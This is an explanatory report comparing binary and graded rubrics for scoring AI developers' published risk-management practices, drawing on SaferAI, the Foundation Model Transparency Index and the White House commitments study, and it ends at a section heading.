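# Graded and yes-or-no scoring of AI developers' risk-management practices

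## What does a disclosure rubric score?

A disclosure rubric is a fixed list of criteria, with scoring rules, for judging what an AI developer (an organisation that builds models, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind) reports about its risk practices. Risk practices are recommended actions for finding, measuring, reducing or governing the risks of an AI system, such as letting outsiders test a model before release. Some rubrics record only whether a developer reports a practice, while others grade how thorough and robust the practice was. Universities and non-profits have been scoring the leading developers since 2023, and the same company can get quite different results under different rubrics.

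Developers disclose information by publishing policies and research papers, answering questionnaires, and attaching a model card (a document describing a model, its test results and its limits) to a release. Their readers include deployers, the organisations that use a developer's model in their own product or work and may inherit its faults. Investors, campaigners, researchers and regulators also read these disclosures, and in some places regulators can now require them by law. A reviewer is anyone outside the developer who judges its disclosures. Reviewers rely on disclosures because they can rarely see anything else. In *Unmitigated?*, a study of 200 of the world's largest companies, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) observe that neither regulators nor researchers can inspect how a company manages the risks of its AI systems.

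### Where the recommended practices come from

Most of the practices come from voluntary guidance. NIST, the US government's standards agency, published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023 and is now revising it. The framework applies to organisations of any size in any sector and groups risk management under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) turned that guidance into specific practices for developers of large models, including red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points). They meant deployers, evaluators and regulators to use the profile to judge how far a developer had followed best practice.

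The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) came out days before the AI Safety Summit that November. It describes nine processes that developers of the most capable models could adopt, without recommending any particular combination. Its advice on outside testing is fairly concrete. Evaluators should be independent, have enough time, get access to versions of the model without its safety mitigations, and be free, with some restrictions, to discuss their results.

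At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made further commitments, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks and to follow current best practice, including internal and external red-teaming. They also promised to be publicly transparent about how they did this, except where transparency would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

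A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify and manage severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. METR found that nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model without new safeguards would pose severe risk, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Nine also set conditions for holding back a release.

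A recommendation has to be turned into a question before it can be scored. The Playbook that NIST issues alongside its framework includes both yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone has reviewed a system for compliance with the law, and questions of degree, such as to what extent the organisation has documented the rules that apply to it. Whoever writes a rubric has to choose between these two kinds of question for every practice on the list.

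### The parts of a rubric

A rubric has five parts: criteria, admissible evidence, a scale, a scorer and a total. All five are easy to see in how *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI project, scores those twelve frameworks.

A criterion is the single thing being judged. SaferAI's rubric has 65 criteria, each with a checklist. One is that the developer has defined, at least in words, the maximum risk it will accept in each risk domain. Its checklist gives economic damage as a possible measure for cyberattacks, and number of deaths for chemical and biological risks.

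Admissible evidence is the material a scorer may consider, and the choice of evidence can change how companies rank. SaferAI's first round, in 2024, covered all public documents. Stelling and colleagues considered only the frameworks, partly because some companies publish far more than others and partly because a paper or model card may describe something the company did only once. They scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. On AI Lab Watch, which has a wider scope, Google DeepMind scores 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, since other scorings also give credit for safety research and model cards.

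Some scorers gather their own evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, supplements public material with a questionnaire for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Five of the nine companies completed it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Scorers also use a cutoff date for evidence. For this index it was 3 June 2026, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, so nothing a company did later could affect its grade. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while METR's *Published company policies* lists five newer versions, up to 3.4.

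A binary indicator is a criterion marked either met or not met. A graded scale has three or more ordered levels, each with an anchor, which is the written description of what earns that level. SaferAI's scale has seven levels from 0% to 100%, and a developer earns 25% on a criterion that its framework addresses partly and in little detail. The Future of Life Institute uses American school grades, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points).

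At SaferAI, one researcher first scored three of the rubric's four sections and a second scored the fourth, then two more reviewed every score. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company in the sample that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and it is probably worth keeping in mind. The Future of Life Institute averages the grades of seven outside experts. When a developer assigns its own answers or grades, the result is a self-assessment.

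SaferAI combines the marks into a total, weighting each criterion by its judged importance and the four sections equally. The totals range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

### Five questions behind one tick

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, both tick a binary indicator that reads "external testing before release". Alder gave a single contractor three days of limited access to its model. Birch gave three independent teams six weeks and published their findings. The tick combines at least five questions: whether the developer disclosed the practice, whether it carried the practice out, how thorough the practice was, how robust it was, and how well anyone checked the claim.

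Alder and Birch score the same on disclosure if the rubric requires only a statement that testing took place. If it requires details, Birch scores higher, because anyone can read its testers' findings, while Alder may not even have named its contractor. Real developers differ in the same way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites Google DeepMind as an example of a developer that often mentions third-party assessment without naming the third parties, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies often don't disclose whom they work with to evaluate risk. The index itself, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scores thirteen companies on 100 indicators of transparency, so it measures disclosure for its own sake rather than as a proxy for something else.

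Alder and Birch also both did what they reported, but a tick alone would not show that, particularly when the evidence for it is a policy about future conduct. A third developer that promised outside testing and then skipped it could receive the same tick. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

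Birch and Alder differ most in thoroughness, meaning how much of a practice's intended scope the developer covered and in what depth. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what testers can do with different amounts of time. In one to three weeks, they can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, using basic prompting and ready-made tests. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break and run them again. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Birch's six weeks amount to 30 business days. Alder's three days are less than even the one week that outside testers had with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

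The thoroughness of testing depends on the testers' access to the model as well as their time. With black-box access, they can put questions to the model and read its answers. With grey-box access, they can also see some of its internal workings and retrain it on their own data. With white-box access, they can work with all of the internals. Charnock and colleagues argue that sampling answers cannot cover the vast range of possible inputs, and that testers with deeper access can find dangerous capabilities that black-box testing misses entirely. Alder's "limited access" was presumably black-box, but Birch's six weeks of testing might have been too, since the description doesn't include the level of access. A careful grader would want to find out which kind Birch's testers had, and whether the three teams examined three different risks or the same one.

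Robustness is how well a practice would hold up under pressure, scrutiny or changed conditions. For Alder, the questions are whether it would still have hired its contractor if the release had been running late, and whether the contractor would have given bad news to a client it hoped to keep. Birch looks better on the second point because it used three independent teams and published their findings. But a long test also has a weakness. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that testers examine something too different from what the public gets. If Birch kept training its model during the six weeks of testing and never had it retested, its testing was thorough but not robust.

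The fifth question is whether anyone has checked the developer's account of its testing, which is separate from whether outside testers examined the model. An assurance level grades how deeply and independently somebody checked a claim, not how good the practice is. Readers have only Alder's word for its claim. Birch's readers can compare its claim with the findings and question three teams, which is better, though they would still want to know whether Birch had a say in what the teams published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes agreements under which a developer can block publication of a review's findings while the purpose and dates of the review stay public. It also warns of a "false sense of security" if people take a company's participation in a review as proof that its practices are adequate. A claim can be fully verified even when the practice it describes is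 poor. For example, an auditor could confirm beyond doubt that Alder's contractor had three days, but that would not make the testing any more thorough.

Published scores on similar questions can differ widely. METR marks accountability, meaning an intention to set up internal and external oversight, as present in all twelve safety frameworks. SaferAI's median score for risk governance across the same twelve companies is 20%, and seven score zero for internal audit. The two results are compatible because a company can mention oversight but describe very little of it.

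SaferAI's percentages, however, grade the oversight that developers describe in their policy documents, not how good that oversight is. The anchor for 90% describes an implementation that appears complete, robust and mature, but the scorers had only the frameworks to read, and Stelling and colleagues say they assess the presence of commitments and not their quality. In their example, a developer could score well for promising a third-party audit and then pick auditors with too little expertise or independence.

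### Why a low score has two readings

Cohere's 8% score could mean that it manages risk badly, or that it manages risk adequately but documents little of what it does. Stelling and colleagues accept that their method may underrate a company with strong internal practices and sparse documentation, and overrate one that makes detailed commitments but follows through poorly. They add that outsiders cannot tell which case applies without independent auditing.

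Saeri and colleagues face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Of the 100 largest companies in the world, 32% did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Some of these companies may not have considered the subject, while others may be dealing with it privately, perhaps to keep a competitive advantage. A company that does acknowledge a risk may be doing so for show. Among the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk and 15% acknowledged misalignment, the danger of AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend. It is hard to believe that the rest had never heard of misalignment, so their silence is only weak evidence that they were unaware of it, and it is not evidence that they manage it well.

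Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. Details of security measures can help an attacker, and the Seoul commitments allow for commercial secrets. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that developers may also be reluctant to disclose practices that would reveal inadequate internal processes. It proposes that developers publish summaries and share the sensitive detail with regulators and trusted third parties. That would help those third parties, but a scorer who works only from public documents would see no more than before.

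Sometimes a scorer cannot use evidence of a practice because it may be out of date. In a 2022 research paper, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, a search for dangers nobody has listed in advance. Stelling and colleagues ask whether a scorer should give credit for the practice if Anthropic's current framework does not mention it. Anthropic may have continued it ever since, or dropped it after one experiment.

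They defend marking developers down for silence by saying they chose criteria that they think developers ought to document publicly. A low score then means that the framework, taken at face value, likely describes inadequate risk management. This seems right for a reader who wants to hold a company to its promises, because nobody can enforce a promise they have never seen. It is less useful to a deployer trying to work out whether a model is safe to build on. If Birch had run the same six weeks of tests but published nothing about them, a scorer following the rules would have had to place it below Alder.

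## Why do many rubrics ask only yes or no?

A binary indicator for outside testing would give Alder and Birch the same mark, even though Birch's testing was far more thorough. People who write such rubrics know this, yet two large scorings of AI companies use only binary indicators. There are good reasons for this choice, most of which stem from the difficulty of judging a vague promise from public documents.

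### From eight promises to thirty questions

In 2023, fifteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included red-teaming their models, protecting children, and securing their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who copies them has the model). The White House did not specify what would count as keeping any of these commitments.

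Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed whether the sixteen companies had kept their commitments. They split each commitment into two to seven indicators, 30 in all, using the commitment's own wording. The commitment on red-teaming became three questions: whether the company red-teams its own models, whether outsiders also red-team them, and whether the testing covers all the risks that the commitment lists. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 if the documents fell short or the scorers found none.

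Wang and colleagues give three reasons for scoring only yes or no. They wanted to break the commitments into distinct pieces, so that a scorer could decide whether there was enough evidence for each. They also expected narrower criteria to leave less room for a scorer's opinion. Finally, yes-or-no scoring lets a scorer concentrate on what separates a yes from a no, a point they credit to the 2023 paper on the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

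The first reason seems the most important, because whoever writes a yes-or-no criterion has to state what counts. The companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which could mean almost anything. To earn that point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did. "Adequate" is still a matter of degree, so scorers need some judgement, but readers can see the criterion and dispute it.

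The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on the commitment to secure model weights, for which Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in their abstract and 23% in their tables. The two figures differ because the text lists Palantir, a data-analysis company, among eleven companies with no points, but the tables give it all three. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

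They also concede that binary indicators are "potentially reductive", and their notes on individual marks give examples. Adobe and Amazon both score 0 for external red-teaming, but the scorers found no evidence at all for Amazon, while Adobe does work with outside security researchers, which they did not think amounted to an organised red-teaming effort. Passing marks also omit information. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues chose to credit any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company was also doing something that undermined it.

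### The trouble with partial credit

A graded scale would have let the scorers give Adobe partial credit for its efforts. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) had used such a scale in June 2023, in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023). Of the draft's 22 requirements for developers, the researchers could assess 12 from public information. They scored ten developers from 0 to 4 on each, for a maximum of 48. Tech Brew (2023) reported the totals for the best-known models: 36 for Hugging Face's open model BLOOM, 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA.

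The scoring guide, *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance*, shows two difficulties with partial credit. First, it rewarded vague answers, since a developer could earn a point for describing its data sources as generically as "Internet data". Second, several criteria did not define each middle score separately. For copyrighted data, a developer earned "2-3 points" for some grounded discussion of specific copyrighted material, but the guide did not distinguish a 2 from a 3.

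Better anchors would fix both faults, so neither is an argument against grading itself. But good anchors take work to write, because a five-level scale has four boundaries to define and defend. A rubric with 100 criteria would need 400 boundaries on that scale, compared with 100 for a yes-or-no rubric.

Four months later, in October 2023, the same centre published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, which had 100 indicators, all binary. The closest thing to an explanation for the switch is the argument about the sharp line between 0 and 1, which Wang and colleagues credit to the Index's first paper. (Bommasani and Klyman worked on both the June rubric and the White House study.) The number of decisions probably mattered too, since scoring ten developers on 12 requirements takes 120 decisions and scoring them on 100 indicators takes 1,000.

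### How a company earns a point on the Index

Stanford CRFM describes the indicators as "concrete, specific, and decidable". One of the original hundred was whether the developer discloses the size of its model. Upstream indicators cover the data, labour and computing power that go into a model. Model indicators cover its properties, abilities and risks, and downstream indicators cover how people use it and under what rules. Many of the indicators concern plain facts, such as which company provided the computing power, and a yes-or-no question about these loses very little information.

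Each indicator has a name, a one-line definition, and notes that set the threshold for a point. The notes describe what would satisfy the indicator and give an example of a good enough disclosure. Two team members score each company separately, then discuss any marks they disagree on. The company sees the result before publication and can object.

One of the better arguments for binary indicators is that they make it easier for companies to contest their scores. A company that disagrees with a 0 can point to the sentence in its documentation that meets the written standard, and the scorers have to accept it or explain why it falls short. It would be harder to argue this way about whether a safety programme deserves a B or a B minus. When the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored ten companies in 2023, all ten responded to their draft scores and eight contested some of them. *The 2025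 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 19 indicators on average, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

A company that knows what earns a point can also tailor its answers to the rubric. In 2025, the Index team gave companies example disclosures for the first time, and IBM followed their format in almost every answer. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the Index's history. If the information is real, this is close to the intended result for an index meant to get companies to publish more. It would be more worrying in a rubric meant to measure how well a company manages risk, because following a format is much easier than running a good safety programme.

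Narrow questions also make it easier to automate the search for evidence. Wang and colleagues supplemented their own reading with an AI search service that looked up what each company had done on each indicator. For the six companies that did not submit a report in 2025, the Index team ran an AI agent alongside its human researchers. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information that the humans had found on 8. People still had to decide whether the agent's findings were relevant, which often took expert knowledge.

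The Index has had three editions, and the one from December 2025 was still the latest on its website in July 2026.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Who prepared the information | Mean score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | original 100 | Index team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | same 100 | the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | revised 100 | 7 companies; Index team for the other 6 | 40.69 | 95 |

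The 2025 mean appears as 40 in the paper's abstract and as 41 on Stanford CRFM's website. The thirteen scores add up to 529, so their mean is 40.69. The abstract rounds this down, and the website rounds it to the nearest whole number.

### What happens when the bar moves

The averages of 58 and about 41 come from different tests, so the drop does not by itself show a sharp decline in openness, though several readers have interpreted it that way. Stanford HAI announced the results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, cites the falling averages as a sign that companies may be releasing models faster than they can document them, which may still be true.

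The Index team had decided that some of its old points were too easy to earn. In 2023 and 2024, a company got a point for clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. The team came to think that an answer as broad as "text generation" was useless. Since 2025, a company has had to list the capabilities it specifically aimed for in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, to get the point. A company that published the same paragraph in both years could therefore drop from 1 to 0 even though it was just as open as before.

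The team relaxed other requirements. For data, companies now need to name only their five largest sources of each kind. A company that lacks some information, such as the energy its cloud provider used, can usually earn the point by saying so and naming whoever has it. The team kept 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, made 36 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones, and wrote 55 new ones.

The mix of companies also changed, and fewer took part. Four of the thirteen were new to the Index, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with scores of 14. In 2024, every company prepared its own report, and much of that year's rise came from information the companies disclosed for the first time in those reports. In 2025, companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those whose reports the Index team prepared.

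*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* acknowledges that all these changes may have contributed to the fall, and tries to separate them. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven went down, including Meta (from 60 to 31) and Mistral (from 55 to 18), while IBM and Writer went up by 31 and 16 points. This comparison removes the effect of the newcomers but not of the new indicators. The most convincing evidence comes from individual disclosures. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. In 2025, neither company disclosed the same information about its newer model. So some companies did become more secretive, but we can't tell from the averages how much of the 17-point fall is due to that.

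A graded scale would have handled the change to the capabilities indicator better. If "text generation" had always scored 1 out of 4, the team could have set the passing score at 3 in 2025 without changing what the old scores meant. This only works if the anchors stay the same, and no scale could have provided past scores for the 55 indicators on topics the Index had not covered before.

### A tick with room to explain

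Singapore's *AI Verify Testing Framework* keeps the yes-or-no question but adds a space for detail. Companies can use this checklist to assess their own AI systems against 11 principles, including transparency, safety and accountability, and outside auditors can use it to check a client's answers. Each item sets out an outcome to aim for, a process for achieving it, and the evidence that would show the company had followed the process. The company then marks the process check as "Yes", "No" or "N/A" (not applicable) and, if necessary, elaborates in detail beside it.

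One item requires a company that chooses a model whose decisions are hard to explain to document its rationale, its risk assessment and the trade-offs. One company could tick "Yes" after writing a paragraph, and another after months of comparing alternatives. Someone who only counts ticks could not tell the two apart, but an auditor who reads the elaborations could, at least if both companies wrote something informative.

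The written elaboration is particularly useful when one yes-or-no answer covers several things. For the item on public reporting, the suggested evidence includes the system's accuracy, confidence scores, intended uses, limitations, risk assessment, red-teaming results and the history of its data, "where applicable". It isn't obvious whether a company that reports five of these seven should tick "Yes" or "No", but it can say which five in the elaboration. If scores need to be comparable, it would be better to split the item into seven.

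An "N/A" option lets scorers leave out indicators that don't apply to a company. Wang and colleagues had no such option when they scored companies on the White House commitments, one of which concerns watermarks and similar labels for AI-generated sound and images. They gave full marks on it to companies that don't make models of this type. Partly as a result, watermarking has the highest average of the eight commitments, at 92%. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. Without those indicators, it would have had 20 points out of 26, or 77% instead of 80%. The effect on a company with a lower score would be larger.

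### Do many small ticks add up to a grade?

Wang and colleagues answer the complaint that binary indicators are reductive by arguing that a rubric can have more of them, each covering something smaller, and that anyone can then combine them into a finer score. They also published their reasons for all 480 marks so that others can rescore the companies by different rules.

The idea is plausible, since Stanford's graded rubric of June 2023 worked partly this way. Six of its twelve criteria were "additive", meaning a developer collected points for separate things. On energy, for example, a developer could earn one point each for disclosing its energy use, its emissions, how it measured them and what it did to reduce them.

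Adding up yes-or-no scores works best when every company that meets a harder indicator also meets the easier ones. Survey researchers call this pattern a Guttman scale. Four of the indicators in the 2025 Index follow it. They concern mitigations, the measures a developer takes during post-training to reduce a model's risks. Eight of the thirteen companies list their mitigations. Five of those eight also explain which risk each mitigation addresses, and three of those five publish tests of how well the mitigations work. No company releases the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. A total of 3 out of 4 therefore means that a company has done everything except make its tests repeatable. The total works like a grade, although the scorers only had to answer yes or no for each indicator.

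The total no longer shows which indicators a developer met once it includes one that isn't a step in the same progression. The Index has a fifth indicator in the same group, on how the developer protects its model weights from theft. DeepSeek and Mistral each score one out of five for the group, but DeepSeek got its point for listing its mitigations and Mistral got its point for describing its protection against theft.

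The White House indicators on red-teaming have a more serious problem. All three concern how many kinds of testing a company did or how many risks it covered, so a company can score well by doing a little of everything. Suppose Alder adds a one-day exercise by its own staff to its contractor's three days, and together the two exercises touch briefly on every risk in the commitment. Alder would score three out of three, for internal testing, external testing and coverage. Suppose Birch leaves all its testing to the three outside teams, and they spend their six weeks on biological and cyber risks alone. Birch would score one out of three, for external testing.

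A company that never tests for a whole class of risk deserves to lose points for breadth, but a rubric could also include yes-or-no items for depth. It might ask whether outside testers had at least 20 business days, whether they had more than black-box access, whether more than one independent team took part, and whether anyone published the findings. Alder would get none of these points. Birch would get three, and the fourth if it gave its testers more than black-box access. Small yes-or-no items can therefore measure thoroughness, provided that whoever writes them can define it in advance as a set of things that are easy to check.

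Each of these ticks still has a sharp cutoff. A developer that allows 19 days for testing gets no credit, while one that allows 60 gets no more than one that allows 20. Adding ticks at 5, 10 and 40 days would smooth this out, but the rubric would then contain a five-level scale for testing time and differ from a graded one mostly in layout.

Other qualities are much harder to break up into yes-or-no items. An expert might judge that a set of tests was badly suited to the model, or that a safety team had a budget and an impressive title but no power to delay a release. A rubric could include items on the team's size, its budget and whom it reports to, and a company could pass all of them even if nobody listened to the team. These judgements depend on how the parts fit together, so adding more items to the rubric doesn't replace them.

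Splitting a practice into more yes-or-no questions also gives it more weight. In the White House study, public reporting has seven indicators, model-weight security has three, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws have two. A company could therefore earn more than twice as many points for reporting well as for securing its weights perfectly. Giving each commitment equal weight instead lowers the average score from 53% to 49% and moves Microsoft ahead of Google. Adding ten questions about the depth of testing would create the same problem on a larger scale, unless the rubric averaged the questions within each practice before combining the practices.

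Publishing the reasons for each mark helps somewhat with rescoring. For example, someone could use the note on Adobe to give it half a point for working with outside researchers. Notes on companies that passed tend to be less useful for rescoring, because the scorers could stop once they had enough evidence for a 1. Amazon earned its point for internal red-teaming because it reports that its staff red-team its AI systems by hand, including its Titan models. The note omits how long they spent, what they looked for and what they found, so anyone who wanted to grade the thoroughness of that work would have to go back to Amazon's own documents, which might not include those details.

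## How do graded rubrics measure thoroughness and robustness?

A graded rubric can give Birch's six weeks of outside testing with three teams more credit than Alder's three days with one contractor, if its anchors describe what makes Birch's testing better. Researchers have tried quite different ways of writing such anchors for safety frameworks. SaferAI splits a framework into 65 narrow criteria and grades them all on the same seven levels. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has proposed seven broad criteria with grades from A to F. The Future of Life Institute gives SaferAI's criteria to a panel of experts, who also grade what developers have done, under separate headings.

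### The same seven levels for every criterion

SaferAI scores each criterion at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A developer scores 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, and 10% if the framework mentions it with almost no detail. It scores 50% for "decent information" with important gaps, and 75% for "substantial detail" with minor gaps. A score of 100% requires "exceptional depth, rigor, and forward-thinking".

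The levels are closer together at the two ends of the scale than in the middle. Stelling and colleagues explain that distinguishing no mention from a bare mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling efforts. The extra precision is often useful, at least at the bottom of the scale, since the median company scores only 18% overall.

Scoring 65 criteria on seven levels would normally require defining 390 boundaries between levels. SaferAI avoids most of this work by using one set of anchors for the whole rubric and adding a short checklist for each criterion. But the same anchors have to fit everything from encryption to whistleblowing, so they use vague words like "decent" and "substantial". Stelling and colleagues concede that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp.

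The anchors also combine how much the framework describes with how good the practice seems to be. They first mention thoroughness at 75%, where implementation "appears thorough", and robustness at 90%. This makes robustness a later stage of thoroughness, but a practice can have either one without the other. Birch's testing would be thorough but not robust if Birch kept changing the model in the meantime. Another developer's testing would be robust but not thorough if it covered only biological risks but took place before every release, with testers whose pay and contracts the developer didn't control. A scorer has to give each developer a single number, and readers can't tell from it which quality was missing.

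One scoring rule deals with robustness directly. It gives a lower score to a developer that says it "may consider" doing something than to one that promises to do it. This makes sense, because a developer that has only promised to consider outside testing can skip it when a release is running late without breaking its word.

Another rule lets developers earn the same score in different ways. For example, a framework that describes its security measures only briefly can still score well if it commits the developer to a strong outside check of them. So far, no company has benefited from this rule on security or safeguards against misuse, because none scored above 25% for outside verification of either.

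### From a checklist to a total

Risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a developer will accept, illustrates how the scoring works. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a complete statement of it could specify a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. Such a statement would be unremarkable in almost any industry, but no AI developer in the sample has made one.

SaferAI uses three criteria of increasing difficulty to assess how a developer defines its risk tolerance. The first requires a tolerance stated in words for every type of risk. The second also requires probabilities, and the third requires both probability and severity in numbers. Two further criteria concern the process, such as whether the developer consulted the public or regulators before setting a tolerance.

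| Company | In words | With probabilities | Fully in numbers | Process | Risk tolerance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 4% |

Meta scored 75% for how it states its risk tolerance in words because its framework lists the outcomes it wants to prevent for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from scams. Google DeepMind scored 10% because its framework refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term. A yes-or-no indicator would probably also have separated these two companies, but it would have had to mark OpenAI and xAI each as a yes or a no.

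The three criteria for the definition have equal weight, so Meta's marks of 75%, 10% and 0% average to 28%. The definition counts for 80% of the risk tolerance mark and the process for the other 20%, which brings Meta down to 22%. Risk tolerance counts for 35% of the section on risk analysis and evaluation. The other 65% depends on whether the developer has turned its tolerance into measurable thresholds. Meta scored 29% on that part and 27% for the whole section.

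The section counts for a quarter of the total. We can therefore work out how much Meta's 75% contributes to its final score by multiplying the weights:

0.75 × 0.33 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.017

Meta received 1.7 of its 21 points for a fairly clear description of the outcomes it wants to avoid. A perfect description would have received 2.3.

Meta's overall mark of 22% is the highest of the twelve, though it looks poor. Companies can't score much better without putting numbers on their risk tolerance, because two of the three criteria on the definition require them, and no company scored above 10% on either. Meta's main failing was that it gave no probabilities, but someone who saw only the 22% might reasonably conclude that it had been evasive.

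The lowest marks are also hard to apply consistently. Meta scored 10% for probabilities because it said it hoped publishing its approach would encourage research on measuring risks and benefits. OpenAI got the same mark for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without saying what chance of this it would accept. xAI also put figures on the harm (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) and gave no numerical probability, but it scored 0%, perhaps because its figures cover only misuse and not loss of control. It is still odd that Meta's stated hope scored higher than xAI's figures. The difference hardly affects the totals, since 10% on this criterion is worth less than a quarter of a point.

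### What the twelve companies scored

The scores for each section vary more than the totals do.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
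| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

xAI and Microsoft have similar totals but almost opposite strengths. xAI describes how someone might use AI to build a biological weapon in five concrete steps, and says very little about its safeguards. Microsoft describes its safeguards in some detail, but not how it decides which risks to look for. Even Cohere, which came last, has the best mark of all twelve (75%) for explaining how it gives priority to the most severe and probable risks.

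The scores above are for older documents, including Anthropic's policy from May 2025. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling", which is the score a company would get if it matched the best framework on every criterion. In decision-making, for example, Microsoft has the best mark for naming who is responsible for each risk (75%), and G42 has the best mark for having a committee of managers that oversees risk (90%). NVIDIA leads on procedures for incidents (75%), and six companies share the best mark for rules on when a release may go ahead (75%). These four marks average 79%, although no single company scores above 54% in this category.

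In the 2026 version of the paper, the peer ceiling across the whole rubric is 54%, or three times the median.

The ceiling is a useful answer to the complaint that SaferAI's standards are unrealistic, because at least one AI company has already published each commitment behind it. It also helps explain the low scores. In risk governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow much of what they lack here from banking, aviation and nuclear power, which have long had risk officers and internal auditors. In risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do parts of this work for AI.

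However, companies may find it easier to publish the commitments behind the ceiling than to keep them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that the paper treats as leading in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Companies with less capable models may make ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, whose framework SaferAI helped write, sets the ceiling alone on three criteria, but excluding it would lower the overall ceiling by only about one and a half points.

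### Where the rubric tests for depth and for strength

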